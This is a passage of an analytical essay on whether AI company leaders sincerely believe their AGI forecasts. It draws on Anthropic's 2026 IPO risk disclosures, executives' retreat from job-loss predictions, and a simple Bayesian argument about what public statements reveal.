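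Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states the company's purpose as the responsible development of "advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. Amodei has avoided the term "AGI" since at least 2024, so its absence here doesn't indicate a retreat. The plan is still extremely ambitious. thezvi reads its core as "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it.

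Readers disagree about how frankly Anthropic's filing describes the danger of AI. The Los Angeles Times calls the company's effort to warn investors remarkable. thezvi thinks Anthropic greatly downplays the danger, mentions existential risk only briefly and tries to sound like a normal company. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* counts 93 pages of risk factors, compared with 38 in SpaceX's filing.

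The length of Anthropic's risk disclosures doesn't settle whether they follow evidence or interest. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* cites Jay Ritter, a professor who studies listings, who says companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. This helps protect them if investors later sue. Anthropic therefore had a legal reason to mention dangers even if it thought them unlikely, and a commercial reason to describe them calmly.

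On thezvi's reading, Anthropic spoke less dramatically to investors than to the public, which is the opposite of what would follow if Tegmark were right about the whole industry. Amodei warned in a public essay that agents might take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, while the company's prospectus treats most problems with AI's behaviour as ordinary engineering problems. Tegmark's charge was mainly about Altman, though, so OpenAI's filing would be a better test. Wehner (2026) reported in June, in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, that OpenAI had submitted its draft confidentially. The company doesn't plan to list until 2027.

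### The retreat on job losses

Leaders also changed their language about jobs in 2026, which is a useful comparison because job losses are easier to check than AGI. In May 2025 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs. A year later, according to Hindustan Times' *Big Tech Has Suddenly Flipped on the AI Jobs Wipeout Scenario*, he was telling businesses that they could use AI to do more with the same resources instead of laying people off.

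Altman admitted error more clearly in May 2026, when he said that the predictions about technology had been roughly right but those about its social and economic effects "pretty wrong". *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then, and that he said his "intuitions were just off".

Amodei has not fully reversed his predictions, though Mousicos counts him among the leaders who did. In a June essay, Amodei said he hadn't wanted to be a "prophet of doom", and he still considered lasting job losses possible. Anthropic's prospectus repeats the warning. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* quotes its statement that AI may cause economic disruption like that of earlier technologies, but "greater in magnitude".

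Mustafa Suleyman predicted in February 2026 that AI would automate most professional computer work within 12 to 18 months. In June he explained that he expected AI to help people complete tasks rather than replace their jobs altogether. These statements are compatible, since an accountant whose software prepares every tax return may still have to find clients and answer for mistakes. But many people had thought he was predicting the loss of jobs, and he waited four months to correct them.

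David Autor, an economist at MIT, suggests two explanations for the wider change. Leaders may have noticed that the labour market wasn't changing as fast as they had expected. Or they may have realised that warning of economic ruin from their own products was "simply bad business".

The first explanation has some support from people who buy AI rather than sell it. In surveys by the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, the share of chief executives who expected AI investments to cause significant job cuts fell from about 46% in January 2025 to 20% in May 2026. Most of these executives had no AI product to protect, but they did have employees to reassure. The two surveys are also too far apart to show whether executives changed their minds before or after AI companies changed their message.

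A study by the financial technology company Ramp and the research firm Revelio Labs found that the companies investing most in AI had increased employment by roughly 10% more than similar companies that hadn't adopted it. The difference may not be due to AI, because a growing company has more money for both AI and new staff. Ford is a more direct example. Its chief executive had said that AI would replace half of American office workers, but the company recently hired several hundred engineers because of concerns about the quality of automated work.

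Autor's second explanation fits the timing better. The labour market didn't change suddenly in May 2026, but several leaders became more optimistic within about a month, just as three AI companies were preparing to go public. The public was also turning against AI. In a poll by researchers at Stanford and Berkeley, 77% of technology founders wanted America to accelerate AI innovation as fast as possible, compared with roughly half of Republicans and about 30% of Democrats. Soon after Meta started laying off 8,000 people, Mark Zuckerberg argued that AI should in theory create more jobs.

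Both explanations are probably partly right. Employment was changing slowly, as leaders said, and public hostility gave them a reason to say so when they did. Public opinion explains their retreat on jobs better than it explains their statements about AGI. Altman predicted AGI by the end of the year only about three months after he admitted being wrong about jobs, and Amodei's warnings became more frightening as the public grew more worried.

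### What outsiders can't know about private belief

None of this shows what the leaders privately believe. Suppose an outsider thinks a chief executive is equally likely to believe or doubt that AGI is near. If believers would publicly predict AGI 90% of the time, and doubters 60% of the time because it attracts investors, then after hearing the prediction, the chance that the executive believes it is

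0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%.

A leader's prediction about AGI is barely any help in judging whether the leader believes it. An action that would go against a doubter's interests is stronger evidence. Suppose 30% of believers would delay training their next model for safety reasons, but only 5% of doubters would. A delay would then raise the chance that a leader is a believer from about 50% to about 86%. These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Anthropic's six-week delay is some evidence that Amodei means what he says, although a company might also delay a model to look responsible.

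Shane Legg's forecast is unusually informative for a similar reason. He predicted human-level AI in the 2020s on his personal blog in 2009, before he co-founded DeepMind and when most people considered the subject eccentric, so he had little to gain from the prediction. His case also shows that a stake in AGI can result from the belief that it is near, rather than cause that belief, since people who expect AGI soon are more likely to start companies to build it.

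The casual way most leaders discuss AGI isn't enough evidence for Romero's conclusion that they don't believe in it. A leader can be sincere and still be influenced by money, because people find it easier to believe things that would make them rich. Silence is also hard to interpret. Anthropic declined to answer the Los Angeles Times's questions about its prospectus, citing rules that restrict what a company can say while preparing to list. Forecasts that leaders wrote and dated privately for colleagues, before they knew how the public or investors would react, would be much better evidence than their interviews.
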